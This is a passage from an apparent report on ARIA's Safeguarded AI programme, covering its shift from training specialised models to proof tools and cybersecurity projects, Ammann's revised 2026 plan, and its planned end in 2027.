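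The programme has changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI models because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It then made cybersecurity the main area of application and dropped a planned funding call for physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

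Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She also accepts points that a careful reviewer would raise about any proof node. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. An organisation that receives a proof from another also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

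ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics' arguments. Even so, the programme has moved to software, where those critics already agreed that formal verification works because code, unlike a street, has an exact mathematical meaning. The existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end, and Ammann still hopes to return to them as the tools improve. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so the claim that proofs can make powerful AI safe in the physical world may still be untested by then.
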